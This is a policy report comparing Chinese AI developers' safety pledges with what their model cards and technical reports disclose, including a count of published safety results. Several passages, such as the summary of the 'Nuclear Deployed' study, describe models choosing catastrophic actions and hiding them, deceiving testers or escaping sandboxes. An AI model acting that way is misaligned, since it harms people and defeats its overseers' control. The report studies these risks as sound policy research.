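# Chinese AI developers' safety pledges compared with what their model documents disclose

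## The two pledges, the companies and the documents

Several of China's leading AI developers have publicly promised to test their models for safety and to tell outsiders how they manage the risks. One of them, Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at an international summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, alongside fifteen companies from other countries. Seven months later, seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments (the Alliance commitments), a similar text from the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The signatories have since released more models and published documents about each one, so readers can compare what the companies promised with what they disclosed.

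Three of the signatories make well-known families of large language models, AI systems that answer questions and write text and code. Zhipu, a Beijing company, makes the GLM models and uses the brand name Z.ai abroad, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, makes models also called DeepSeek. Zhipu signed both pledges, while Alibaba and DeepSeek signed only the Alliance commitments.

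Both pledges are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them. Chinese regulation also leaves much to the companies. The newsletter ChinAI points to an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan on how China's rules for the most advanced AI do not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm). The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. A company's own promises therefore matter more than they would under a stricter law.

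### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, which followed the UK's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and produced separate texts for governments and companies. China had signed the governments' declaration at Bletchley, but the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) does not list it among the ten countries that backed the leaders' text alongside the European Union. Zhipu therefore signed a company pledge at a summit whose main declaration its own government did not back.

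The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Those that had not yet published a safety framework, which describes how a company measures and limits severe risks, were to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the same announcement, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, called AI safety a crucial responsibility.

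Zhipu was the only Chinese company on that list, though the organisers had wanted more. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, and cautions against reading other Chinese companies' absence as a lack of interest.

On 7 February 2025, the UK government added the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic to the list (MLex, 2025). That made twenty companies, three of them Chinese. The French summit opened in Paris three days later, which left the newcomers almost no time to meet the deadline for a safety framework. The change log on the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page showed no later additions as of June 2026.

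### The Alliance commitments

The AI Industry Alliance issued its own pledge on 24 December 2024. The Alliance is nominally an industry group but has close ties to the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs its secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the Alliance's secretary-general. Singer thinks this backing gives the promises particular weight in China. As precedent, he cites recommendations that Alliance working groups made in 2019 and 2020, which became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

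Singer also compared the two pledges and found similar, sometimes identical, language. He considers this good reason to believe that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. But the Seoul commitments centre on deciding in advance which risks are intolerable, while the Alliance commitments give more space to protecting data and infrastructure. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, draws much the same contrast.

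The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) ends with the seventeen first signatories. The English translation gives their legal names, and some of the best-known companies are hard to spot: DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". Under their usual names, they are:

- Newer language model developers: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.
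- Large technology companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, 360 Security Technology and Volcano Engine, which belongs to ByteDance.
- Older AI specialists: iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and Fourth Paradigm.
- Telecoms operators: China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

According to Concordia AI, CAICT later asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluation. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as reference points.

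A revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks. CAICT led the drafting, and the revision added a promise on international cooperation and new wording on the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that a new CAICT website listed five signatories in addition to the original seventeen: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. The website also summarised 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments, but too generically to reveal much about any single company.

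It is unclear whether DeepSeek has accepted the revised wording. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader replied beneath the article that this is misleading, because the July text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were implementing the original. Since both accounts have DeepSeek signing in December 2024, it is safest to hold the company to that text and not to the additions of July 2025.

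### Which pledge applies to which developer

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Signed, May 2024 | Signed, December 2024 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Signed, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed, December 2024 |
| MiniMax | Signed, by February 2025 | Signed, December 2024 |
| 01.AI | Signed, by February 2025 | Signed, December 2024 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), part of the American nonprofit's grading of AI companies, also lists Zhipu as a signatory and the other two main developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, as non-signatories. MLex lists Alibaba among the backers of Zhipu and MiniMax, which both signed in Seoul, but investing in a signatory does not commit the investor to the pledge.

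Zhipu agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek never agreed to this, so it is wrong to fault them for missing the deadline.

### Open weights

A language model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface, or it can release an open-weight model by offering the weights for download. All three developers have released major open-weight models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* judges that Chinese open-weight models have matched or even surpassed their global counterparts in capability and adoption. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers from the free distribution of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 that officials in Beijing did not consider their release an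 unacceptable risk.

Open weights matter for safety because they weaken the developer's control. On its own servers, a company can screen questions and answers, block a user or withdraw the model. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that these server-side guardrails do not come with the weights. People who download a model can also retrain it to refuse less. The developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, so a dangerous ability discovered after release is much harder to contain. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for models that stay on a server.

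The two routes can also open on different days. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability. They appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A safety result published between two such dates would come too late for the first users but in time for those who download the weights.

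### Model documentation and safety frameworks

Developers describe a model in several kinds of document, and together these make up its model documentation:

- A technical report is a research paper on how the developer built the model and how it performed in tests. It can run to dozens of pages.
- A model card is a shorter description, usually on the page where people download the weights.
- A launch post is the announcement on the company's website or blog.
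- An evaluation note gives the results of particular tests, sometimes after the launch.

Companies also publish general explanations that are not specific to one model. One DeepSeek page, for example, explains the basic principles and training methods behind its models, with the stated aim of helping people use them properly. Such a page can make a company more transparent even if it includes no test results.

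A safety framework covers the whole company. It sets out which severe risks the company tests for, what level of risk is intolerable, and what the company will do if a model reaches that level. A risk threshold is the level at which a company says it will add protections or withhold a model. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company publishes a safety framework to show that it has kept its other promises.

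A framework sets out a company's rules, and its model documentation should contain evidence that it followed them. A company might publish thresholds but never report how close its models come to them, or test a model carefully without stating what it will do if the result is bad. A framework can also be incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes the decision.

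Observers disagree about whether Zhipu has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute recorded one in November 2025, with implementation in progress. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. DeepSeek, which had no such obligation, published a summary of its own risk policy on 3 December 2026.

### Content security and frontier risk

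The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". Translators of the pledges have had to choose between them, and the English version of the July 2025 text often uses both words where the Chinese has one. A Chinese company that reports "safety testing" may therefore mean safety testing or security testing, which are quite different.

Content security means keeping a model's output free of illegal, politically forbidden or offensive material. It has a strong political side in China. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research finding that political requirements have increasingly entered the country's technical standards for generative AI. A simple test would be to ask the model many questions on forbidden subjects and count how often it refuses or gives an acceptable answer.

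Frontier risk is severe harm that a highly capable model makes possible, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, or humans losing control of the model. DeepSeek's new policy covers these dangers and also harmful manipulation, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). A frontier risk evaluation tests whether a model has an ability or tendency that could lead to such harm.

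*Nuclear Deployed* (2025), a paper co-written by Xu Wei of Tsinghua University, for example, tests whether language models tend to choose catastrophic actions and deceive people about them. According to Concordia AI's summary, the researchers had twelve leading models act as autonomous agents in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics, over 14,400 runs. Many models chose harmful actions without anyone prompting them to, then tried to cover them up. Models that reasoned better were often riskier.

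Passing a content test implies very little about how a model would do on a frontier risk evaluation, and vice versa. A model could refuse every question about a banned political topic and still write working code to break into a hospital's computers. Another could be too weak to help any attacker and still fail a content test badly. The two overlap somewhat, since a question about making a nerve agent could appear in either. But a content test checks whether the model declines to answer, while a frontier risk evaluation may need to measure how much the model could help if it did not decline. For models with open weights, the frontier risk evaluation matters more, because users may be able to remove the refusals.

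### Timeline

- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments; Zhipu is the only Chinese one.
- 24 December 2024: seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, sign the Alliance commitments.
- 7 February 2025: the UK government adds MiniMax and 01.AI to the Seoul list.
- 10–11 February 2025: the AI Action Summit takes place in Paris. Seoul signatories were to publish their safety frameworks before it.
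- 15 March 2025: CAICT's date for Alliance signatories to report on their progress.
- 26 July 2025: CAICT and its partners release the revised Alliance commitments in Shanghai.
- 14 August 2026: Zhipu launches GLM-5.3 without its weights.
- 28 August 2026: Zhipu releases the GLM-5.3 weights.
- 3 December 2026: DeepSeek publishes a summary of its risk policy.

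## What the pledges require companies to publish

Whether Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have broken their promises depends on the exact wording of the two pledges. Both contain far more promises to act than to publish information about those actions. A company could test a model for hacking ability, as it had promised, and never publish the results.

### The safety framework and its deadline

The Seoul commitments open with a promise to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. This promise is the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the document and see when it came out.

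The framework also had to include the company's thresholds for intolerable risk. The UK Government wrote in its announcement that companies would release these before the French summit, and the law firm Freshfields read the pledge the same way. A company that published its framework on time but left the thresholds for a later edition would have only partly kept its pledge. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, but they must publish the change and their reasons.

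Published frameworks differ considerably. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which the American research nonprofit updated in December 2025, compares the twelve that companies had published by then. All twelve describe protections for deployed models, but only nine contain capability thresholds, and only nine set conditions for halting a release. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds. This does not necessarily breach the Seoul commitments, because signatories may also define thresholds by estimated risk, by safeguards or by the setting in which people use the model. Still, a published framework may not contain usable thresholds.

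### The eight Seoul clauses

Eight numbered clauses follow. Each covers something companies "will" do, but much of the detail is qualified by "should" or "as appropriate", which makes those parts much weaker.

Clause I of the Seoul pledge commits companies to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before deployment, but it calls for assessment before and during training only "as appropriate". Companies should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, summarizes the pledge as a promise to complete specified tests before release. This makes the pledge sound stricter than it is, because companies choose the tests themselves.

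Clause II, the core of the pledge, commits companies to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it. They must then check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is. A note at the end of the pledge adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one, so a company that only wrote "we will not release dangerous models" would not have set a threshold. OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, is more concrete. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

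The rest of clause II is worded less strongly. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They should take input from trusted outsiders, including their home government "as appropriate", and stay in line with relevant international agreements that government has joined. A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered, which is China in Zhipu's case.

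Clause III commits companies to explaining how they choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds, but lets them decide which safeguards to use. The pledge gives two examples, changing how the system behaves and securing "unreleased model weights". Securing the weights no longer helps once a company has published them, so an open-weight developer depends mostly on the changes it made to the model's behaviour, which users may be able to undo.

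Under Clause IV, companies commit to set out explicit processes for what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They will continue to develop or deploy the model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In extreme cases, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the most demanding promise in the pledge, since it could require a company to give up a product. But it depends on the company's own judgement, and a company that sets its thresholds very high may never have to act on it.

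Clause V commits companies to "continually invest" in their ability to meet the earlier commitments and to take account of new standards and research. It doesn't specify an amount or a share of the budget, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken this promise unless it closed its safety team.

Clause VI, on internal accountability, is a bit firmer. Companies pledge to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources", and to keep their internal governance under review. An outsider could check whether a company has put someone in charge of safety, but would struggle to check whether that person has enough staff.

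In Clause VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out clauses I to VI. The promise is firm, but companies may withhold information whose release would increase risk, as well as some sensitive commercial information.

Clause VIII commits companies to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, judging the framework and checking that the company follows it. It does not require companies to involve outsiders, but a company that involves none must say so to comply.

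The Seoul pledge's eight clauses come after a list of best practices that signatories commit to implement. Part of the list closely follows the wording of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), an earlier pledge for AI companies. Under the White House text, companies encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities by setting up bounty systems, contests or prizes, or by adding AI to their existing bug bounty programmes. The Seoul list has almost the same heading but doesn't explain how companies should do this.

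Two items on the Seoul list matter for model documentation. Companies commit to internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats", and to reporting publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The second is the only part of the pledge that plainly calls for publishing facts about the models themselves.

### Which models the Seoul commitments cover

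These requirements apply only to frontier AI, which the pledge defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this definition would exempt any company a few months behind the leader, and a Chinese signatory could argue that its models don't qualify.

The argument is weak. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul, and they could not all have had one of the most advanced models, so this reading would mean that many of them promised very little. The UK Government also expected a framework from every signatory, without exempting those further behind. Singer judged in January 2025 that Chinese companies were clearly producing models at the frontier, especially open ones.

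### What a company may keep secret

Clause VII allows secrecy where transparency would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

The risk exception is easy to justify in some cases. If a company tests whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent, the test questions and the model's best answers might help an attacker, so the company should keep them private. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that the company ran the test, or that the model stayed below the threshold.

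Publishing a bad result is riskier. If a company reports that its open-weight model is very good at breaking into hospital computers, attackers learn which model to download, but the people who defend hospitals learn about it too. And if the result is above the company's threshold, the company should be withholding the model anyway until it has reduced the risk.

The commercial exception applies only when the information is sensitive and the harm from revealing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. Details of training data and methods could qualify, but a summary of a hacking test seldom would, particularly from a company that gives the model itself away. The company makes this judgement itself, and the pledge has no procedure for anyone to review it.

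Both exceptions apply only "insofar as" publication would cause the harm they cover. A company may leave out dangerous or sensitive details but can't use them as a reason to skip the whole subject. A short statement with few numbers might be acceptable, but silence about severe risks is hard to defend.

Under the pledge, companies should still share the details they can't publish with "trusted actors", including their home government or a body it appoints, "as appropriate". This promise is loosely worded, and the pledge doesn't define a trusted actor. It also makes the pledge harder to check. If Zhipu published nothing about a test, it could still have sent the results to the Chinese government without announcing it. But private sharing doesn't replace public disclosure. The pledge calls the privately shared material "more detailed information", which implies that the public gets a less detailed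 version.

### Test results or a general account

It is less clear whether a Seoul signatory must publish results for each model. In Clause VII, signatories promise transparency on "the implementation of the above", which could mean only describing who runs the tests, which risks they cover and what happens after a bad result. The UK Government seems to have read it roughly this way. Its announcement mentions transparency on the companies' "approaches", and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, spoke of transparency and accountability on their "plans". None of the eight clauses mentions scores, model cards or launch dates.

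On the other hand, a company implements clause I by assessing actual models and clause II by checking whether one has crossed a threshold, so it can hardly show that it has done either without mentioning any model. The best-practice list also includes reporting capabilities, and hacking is a capability, so a report that gives a model's coding scores but omits its cyberattack capabilities is arguably incomplete.

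The Seoul commitments are best read as requiring signatories to publish enough for readers to tell that they assessed their frontier models for severe risks, and probably whether any of those models crossed a threshold. A sentence or two per model could be enough, and signatories don't have to publish a table of scores with every release.

The pledge doesn't require disclosure at launch either. Companies must assess a model before deploying it, but the pledge sets no deadline for publishing the results. A company could release a model's weights for download, publish the results a month later, and still comply with the pledge's wording.

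### The six Alliance clauses

The Alliance commitments do not define frontier AI and apply to AI models generally. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, contains the December 2024 text in English. Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a repost of a CAICT announcement, contains the July 2025 reissue in both languages. The English of the reissue's first five clauses is almost the same as in December, so the Chinese version of those clauses is a good guide to what the signatories promised in December. Few of the promises are qualified with "as appropriate", but many are so general that a company could keep them in very different ways.

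In the opening clause, signatories pledge to put someone in charge of AI safety, set up specialist teams, manage risks throughout development and deployment, and set out how they identify and respond to risks. Outsiders can check some of this if the company describes its organisation.

Signatories also set "safety risk baselines" (安全风险基线). The English text calls for "realistic" baselines, while the Chinese is closer to "in line with actual needs". The baselines are the nearest thing to a threshold in the Alliance commitments, but they are much weaker. They need not concern severe risks, so a rule that 95% of a model's answers on forbidden topics must be acceptable would count. Companies need not publish their baselines, and the commitments specify no consequence if a model falls short.

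The same clause commits signatories to taking appropriate safety measures when they open-source a model. The Seoul commitments have no such line, and the clause is relevant here because Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek all release open weights. But the companies decide which measures are appropriate. These could include removing dangerous material from the training data, delaying the release of the weights or just adding a warning to the licence.

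The testing clause firmly commits signatories to having specialist teams red-team their models before releasing or updating them. The English version uses the phrase "rigorously test", but the Chinese has no word for "rigorously". The clause is broader in scope than the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models and don't specifically mention updates. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, plus performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The list omits cyberattacks and biological weapons, though its priorities are sensible for a bank or hospital that wants to use a chatbot. The clause doesn't require companies to publish their test results.

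The clauses on data and infrastructure are detailed, but almost all the measures in them are internal. Signatories pledge to watch for data poisoning (harmful or false material planted in the training data), encrypt operational data and stop their models from leaking private information. They also pledge to run regular penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins, and to prepare for emergencies. They promise to "identify and report" weaknesses in their infrastructure, without specifying to whom.

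The transparency clause matters most for model documentation. It commits signatories to disclosing their safety governance measures and providing clear information about a model's capabilities, suitable fields and limitations. The Chinese text is firmer than the English, using 公开披露 ("publicly disclose") where the English has "provide clear information". But it also uses 功能, which means "functions" more than "abilities", so a company could describe what its model is for without discussing everything the model can do.

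Signatories also pledge to inform the public of potential risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others". This ties disclosure to individual models more clearly than clause VII of the Seoul commitments does, and it has no exceptions for disclosures that would reveal commercial secrets or increase risk. However, a line in the terms of service warning that answers may be wrong would arguably be enough.

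In the last clause of the December 2024 text, which covers research, signatories pledge to assess risks in new applications such as robots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) and to share their research findings with the public. The risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", which is the closest the text comes to naming a frontier risk. A company that studied whether its agents escape human control would be expected to publish the findings, but it hasn't promised to run such a study before each release.

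### Thresholds, deadlines and withholding a model

Signatories of either pledge promise to red-team their models, make someone responsible for safety, describe what their models can and cannot do, and put resources into safety research. But the Alliance commitments have no thresholds for intolerable risk, no deadline and no duty to withhold a model.

CAICT has since gone further on thresholds than the pledge it drafted. In its January 2026 report, it advises developers to set risk criteria for frontier risks, which determine how much risk a company will accept, and uses OpenAI's framework as an example. This advice doesn't change what companies signed in December 2024.

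The Alliance commitments also set no date by which companies must publish anything. CAICT later asked for progress reports, but according to Concordia AI it did so to compile best practices for the industry, so a company could respond without telling the public anything.

The biggest gap is probably the lack of a duty to withhold a dangerous model. An Alliance signatory promises to test a model before release, but not to act on the result in any particular way. It could find that a model writes working malware, release it anyway and still have kept its promise to test. Its promises to take appropriate measures for open-source models and to tell the public about risks would be harder to keep, but a mild warning and some refusal training might satisfy both.

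Singer suggests a possible reason for the difference, though the drafters haven't confirmed it. China wants AI to boost its economy, and after the crackdown on technology companies during the COVID years, its government wants to show that it isn't overregulating. Strict red lines could suggest the opposite.

### A checklist for comparing pledges with releases

Outsiders can check the following points from published documents:

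| Question | Seoul commitments | Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the company published a safety framework? | Required by 10 February 2025 | Not required |
| 2. Has it published thresholds for intolerable risk? | Required | Not required |
| 3. Has it promised to withhold a model if it cannot keep the risk below a threshold? | Required | Not required |
| 4. Has it shown that it tested this model for safety before release? | Testing for severe risks required, with some public account | Testing required, but not publication |
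| 5. Has it published a frontier risk evaluation of this model? | Some account required, but not scores | Not required |
| 6. Has it described this model's capabilities, limitations and risks? | Required for capabilities and limitations | Required for all three |
| 7. Has it explained what part outsiders play in checking its work? | Required, even if they play none | Not required |

Questions 1, 2, 3 and 7 are about the company, so one answer covers all its models until it changes its policy. Questions 4, 5 and 6 need a new answer for each release. A "no" suggests a broken promise only if the company signed a pledge that requires it to publish the information. Even then, an exception in clause VII of the Seoul commitments may apply.

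### An invented example

Suppose a company that has signed both pledges releases an open-weight model called Heron. According to the model card, Heron refused 97% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and 0.5% of its answers were toxic (abusive or hateful). The company ran both tests in the week before the release. It also gives scores for coding and mathematics and warns that Heron sometimes invents facts. It has no safety framework and has published nothing about hacking, weapons or loss of control.

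The answers to questions 4 and 6 are "yes", though only just. The other five are "no".

The company has done most of what it promised under the Alliance commitments. It tested Heron before release, described what the model can do and mentioned at least one risk. It is fair to ask what safety measures it took before releasing the weights and where it has disclosed its safety governance. But the lack of a published frontier risk evaluation does not by itself break the pledge.

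The company is clearly in breach of the Seoul commitments. It has no framework, no thresholds, no rule for withholding a model and no explanation of the role of outsiders. The 97% jailbreak score doesn't help much with question 5 either, because it only measures how often Heron refused, even if some of the prompts asked for malware.

If the company had published a full framework on time, including a threshold for hacking ability and an explanation of who reviews its work, Question 5 would be the main problem. The company might have tested Heron for hacking, found nothing alarming and told only its government. It would then be fair to say that the company hasn't shown it kept its promise, which is a milder criticism than saying it broke it. One sentence in the model card saying that the company tested Heron's hacking ability and found it below the threshold would probably settle the matter.

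If the company had signed only the Alliance commitments, as Alibaba and DeepSeek did, none of the five "no" answers would mean it had broken a pledge, even if Heron turned out to be highly capable at hacking.

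## What counts as a published safety result, and how many there are

A company can use the words "safety testing" for a check on swear words or for a month of attempts to get help with a nerve agent. Comparing releases fairly takes a stricter term. A published frontier risk evaluation has five parts:

- A named model. Readers need to know which version the developer tested, because a result for "our latest model" is almost useless a year later.
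- A named risk. "Safety" is too broad, but "help with making a biological weapon" is specific enough.
- A method. This covers what the testers asked the model to do, which tools it had and whether it was free to refuse.
- A result. This is usually a figure, but a clear finding that the model is above or below a stated threshold also works.
- A date. Without one, readers can't tell whether the result was out by launch day.

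A published evaluation can be short. For example, the makers of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, might write on launch day that it solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises, working alone with standard tools and with its refusal training removed. That is enough detail that readers could object that 40 exercises are too few or too easy.

A safety result counts even if someone other than the developer ran the tests. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is an outside evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned for a fee agreed in advance. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings. Outside results can be very informative about a model, but they are evidence of the developer's own openness only if the developer commissioned them or helped to publish them.

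This definition is stricter than either pledge. One sentence per model would probably satisfy the Seoul commitments, and it could give a result without describing the method. Outsiders could then hold the company to that statement but could not tell whether the test was any good.

### Near misses

Companies publish many statements that resemble a frontier risk evaluation but lack at least one of the parts. The examples below are invented:

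| Statement about Heron | What is missing |
|---|---|
| The model card says that the company trained Heron to be safe. | A specific risk, a method and a result |
| Heron gave acceptable answers to 98% of questions on sensitive topics. | A frontier risk |
| Heron beat its rivals on a cybersecurity benchmark. | Any assessment of the harm this makes possible |
| Heron has a certificate from a national safety assessment. | A specific risk, a method and a detailed result |
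| The chief executive told a newspaper that the company had tested Heron for biological risks. | A method and a result |

Safety training is meant to change a model's behaviour, and an evaluation checks whether it did. If a developer describes only the training, readers have to assume it worked.

Scores labelled "safety" can have nothing to do with severe harm, as with CAICT's safety benchmark. The first version, in April 2024, had categories called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", which at least touch on loss of control. But according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the update of 8 May 2025 contained only results on hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts. Of the three Chinese safety benchmarks the newsletter checked, CAICT's was the only one that seemed to get regular updates. A low hallucination rate is good for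 most users, but it would also make a model more useful to an attacker.

The hardest results to classify are capability benchmarks in risky fields. A benchmark for finding software flaws measures much the same ability as a hacking evaluation, and a very high score should worry readers whatever the developer's reason for publishing it. But a developer that publishes the score to attract customers may never have considered what a criminal could do with the model, and has no commercial reason to measure abilities it can't sell, such as help with growing a virus. The score is therefore evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show that the developer assessed the risk. Adding a paragraph on what the score means for attackers and defenders would be enough to make it a safety evaluation.

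ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme in which companies register their models and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises results. The certificates' usefulness depends on how much CAICT publishes. It tested fifteen DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in July 2025, but most of the reported results were anonymous, so readers can't match them to a release.

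When a company mentions a test only to journalists or investors, that is an even weaker form of disclosure. These mentions rarely include a method or a numerical result, and people who download the model are unlikely to see them.

### The SemiAnalysis count

On 8 October 2026, the Californian technology research firm SemiAnalysis published *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, which counts safety results from nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu. It covers 857 releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026. The researchers could match a published result to a specific model for only 31 of those releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

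According to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), from the Russian cybersecurity news site SecurityLab, the count included specific published results for a particular version of a model. These results could concern harmful answers, attempts to get around safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

The releases divide up as follows:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
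|---|---|---|
| A result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| A result, timing unstated | 6 | 0.7% |
| A claim about safety testing, without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| Testing known only from press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

The six results with unstated timing are what remains of the 31 after subtracting the nine early and sixteen late ones.

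The sixteen results came out a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. A result published after six weeks is still useful for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but it comes too late for many people who download open weights. After 349 days, a newer model has often replaced the one in the report.

The ten releases that mention safety testing but give no figures might have moved to a higher row if their developers had added a figure and a sentence about the method. There are only ten, so treating vague claims more strictly or more loosely would hardly change the overall result. Counting all ten, and the three from press and investor accounts, would raise the share from 3.6% to 5.1%.

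### How many results concern frontier risk

A toxicity score or a refusal rate was enough for inclusion, so 31 is an upper limit on the number of releases with a published frontier risk evaluation, and the real number is almost certainly lower. SecurityLab reports that four of the nine launch documents covered behavioural safety (how a model responds), and that only three documents included tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities.

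SecurityLab does not specify whether it counted those three among the nine launch documents or among all 31 results. If three is the total for all 31, about 0.35% of releases had a published test for either danger. If it is the total for only the launch documents, the other 22 results could include more such tests, for a total of 3 to 25, or at most 2.9% of releases. Both percentages assume that each document covers one release.

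The lower end of this range is more plausible. Toxicity and refusal tests are easy to run, because a company can use a ready-made list of questions and count the answers. A serious biological test needs specialists who can judge whether the model's advice would work. SecurityLab also writes that GLM-5.3 came closer than the other models to an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that even its documents may have fallen somewhat short. By the five-part definition, there may be fewer than three complete evaluations.

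Chinese regulation probably explains part of this. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai by the China centre of the Asia Society, an American organisation, says regulators focus mainly on information security and content governance. It also says leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. If a company tests mainly what its regulator checks, most of the results it can publish will be about content.

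The government has started to discuss more severe risks. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to SecurityLab, it mentions models that improve themselves, deceive the people or systems testing them, or break out of the isolated environments where developers run them. But it sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models.

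Several people Asia Society spoke to also blamed American restrictions on computing hardware, which they said can leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. This might explain why a lab runs fewer tests, but it is a poor explanation for withholding the results of finished tests, since publishing them takes almost no computing power.

### What counts as a release

The 3.6% figure also depends on what SemiAnalysis counted as a release. Developers often offer a model in several sizes and later publish updated versions, or snapshots, and SemiAnalysis counted each size and snapshot separately. A developer that publishes test results for only its largest model can have a low rate, because the smaller versions count as releases without results.

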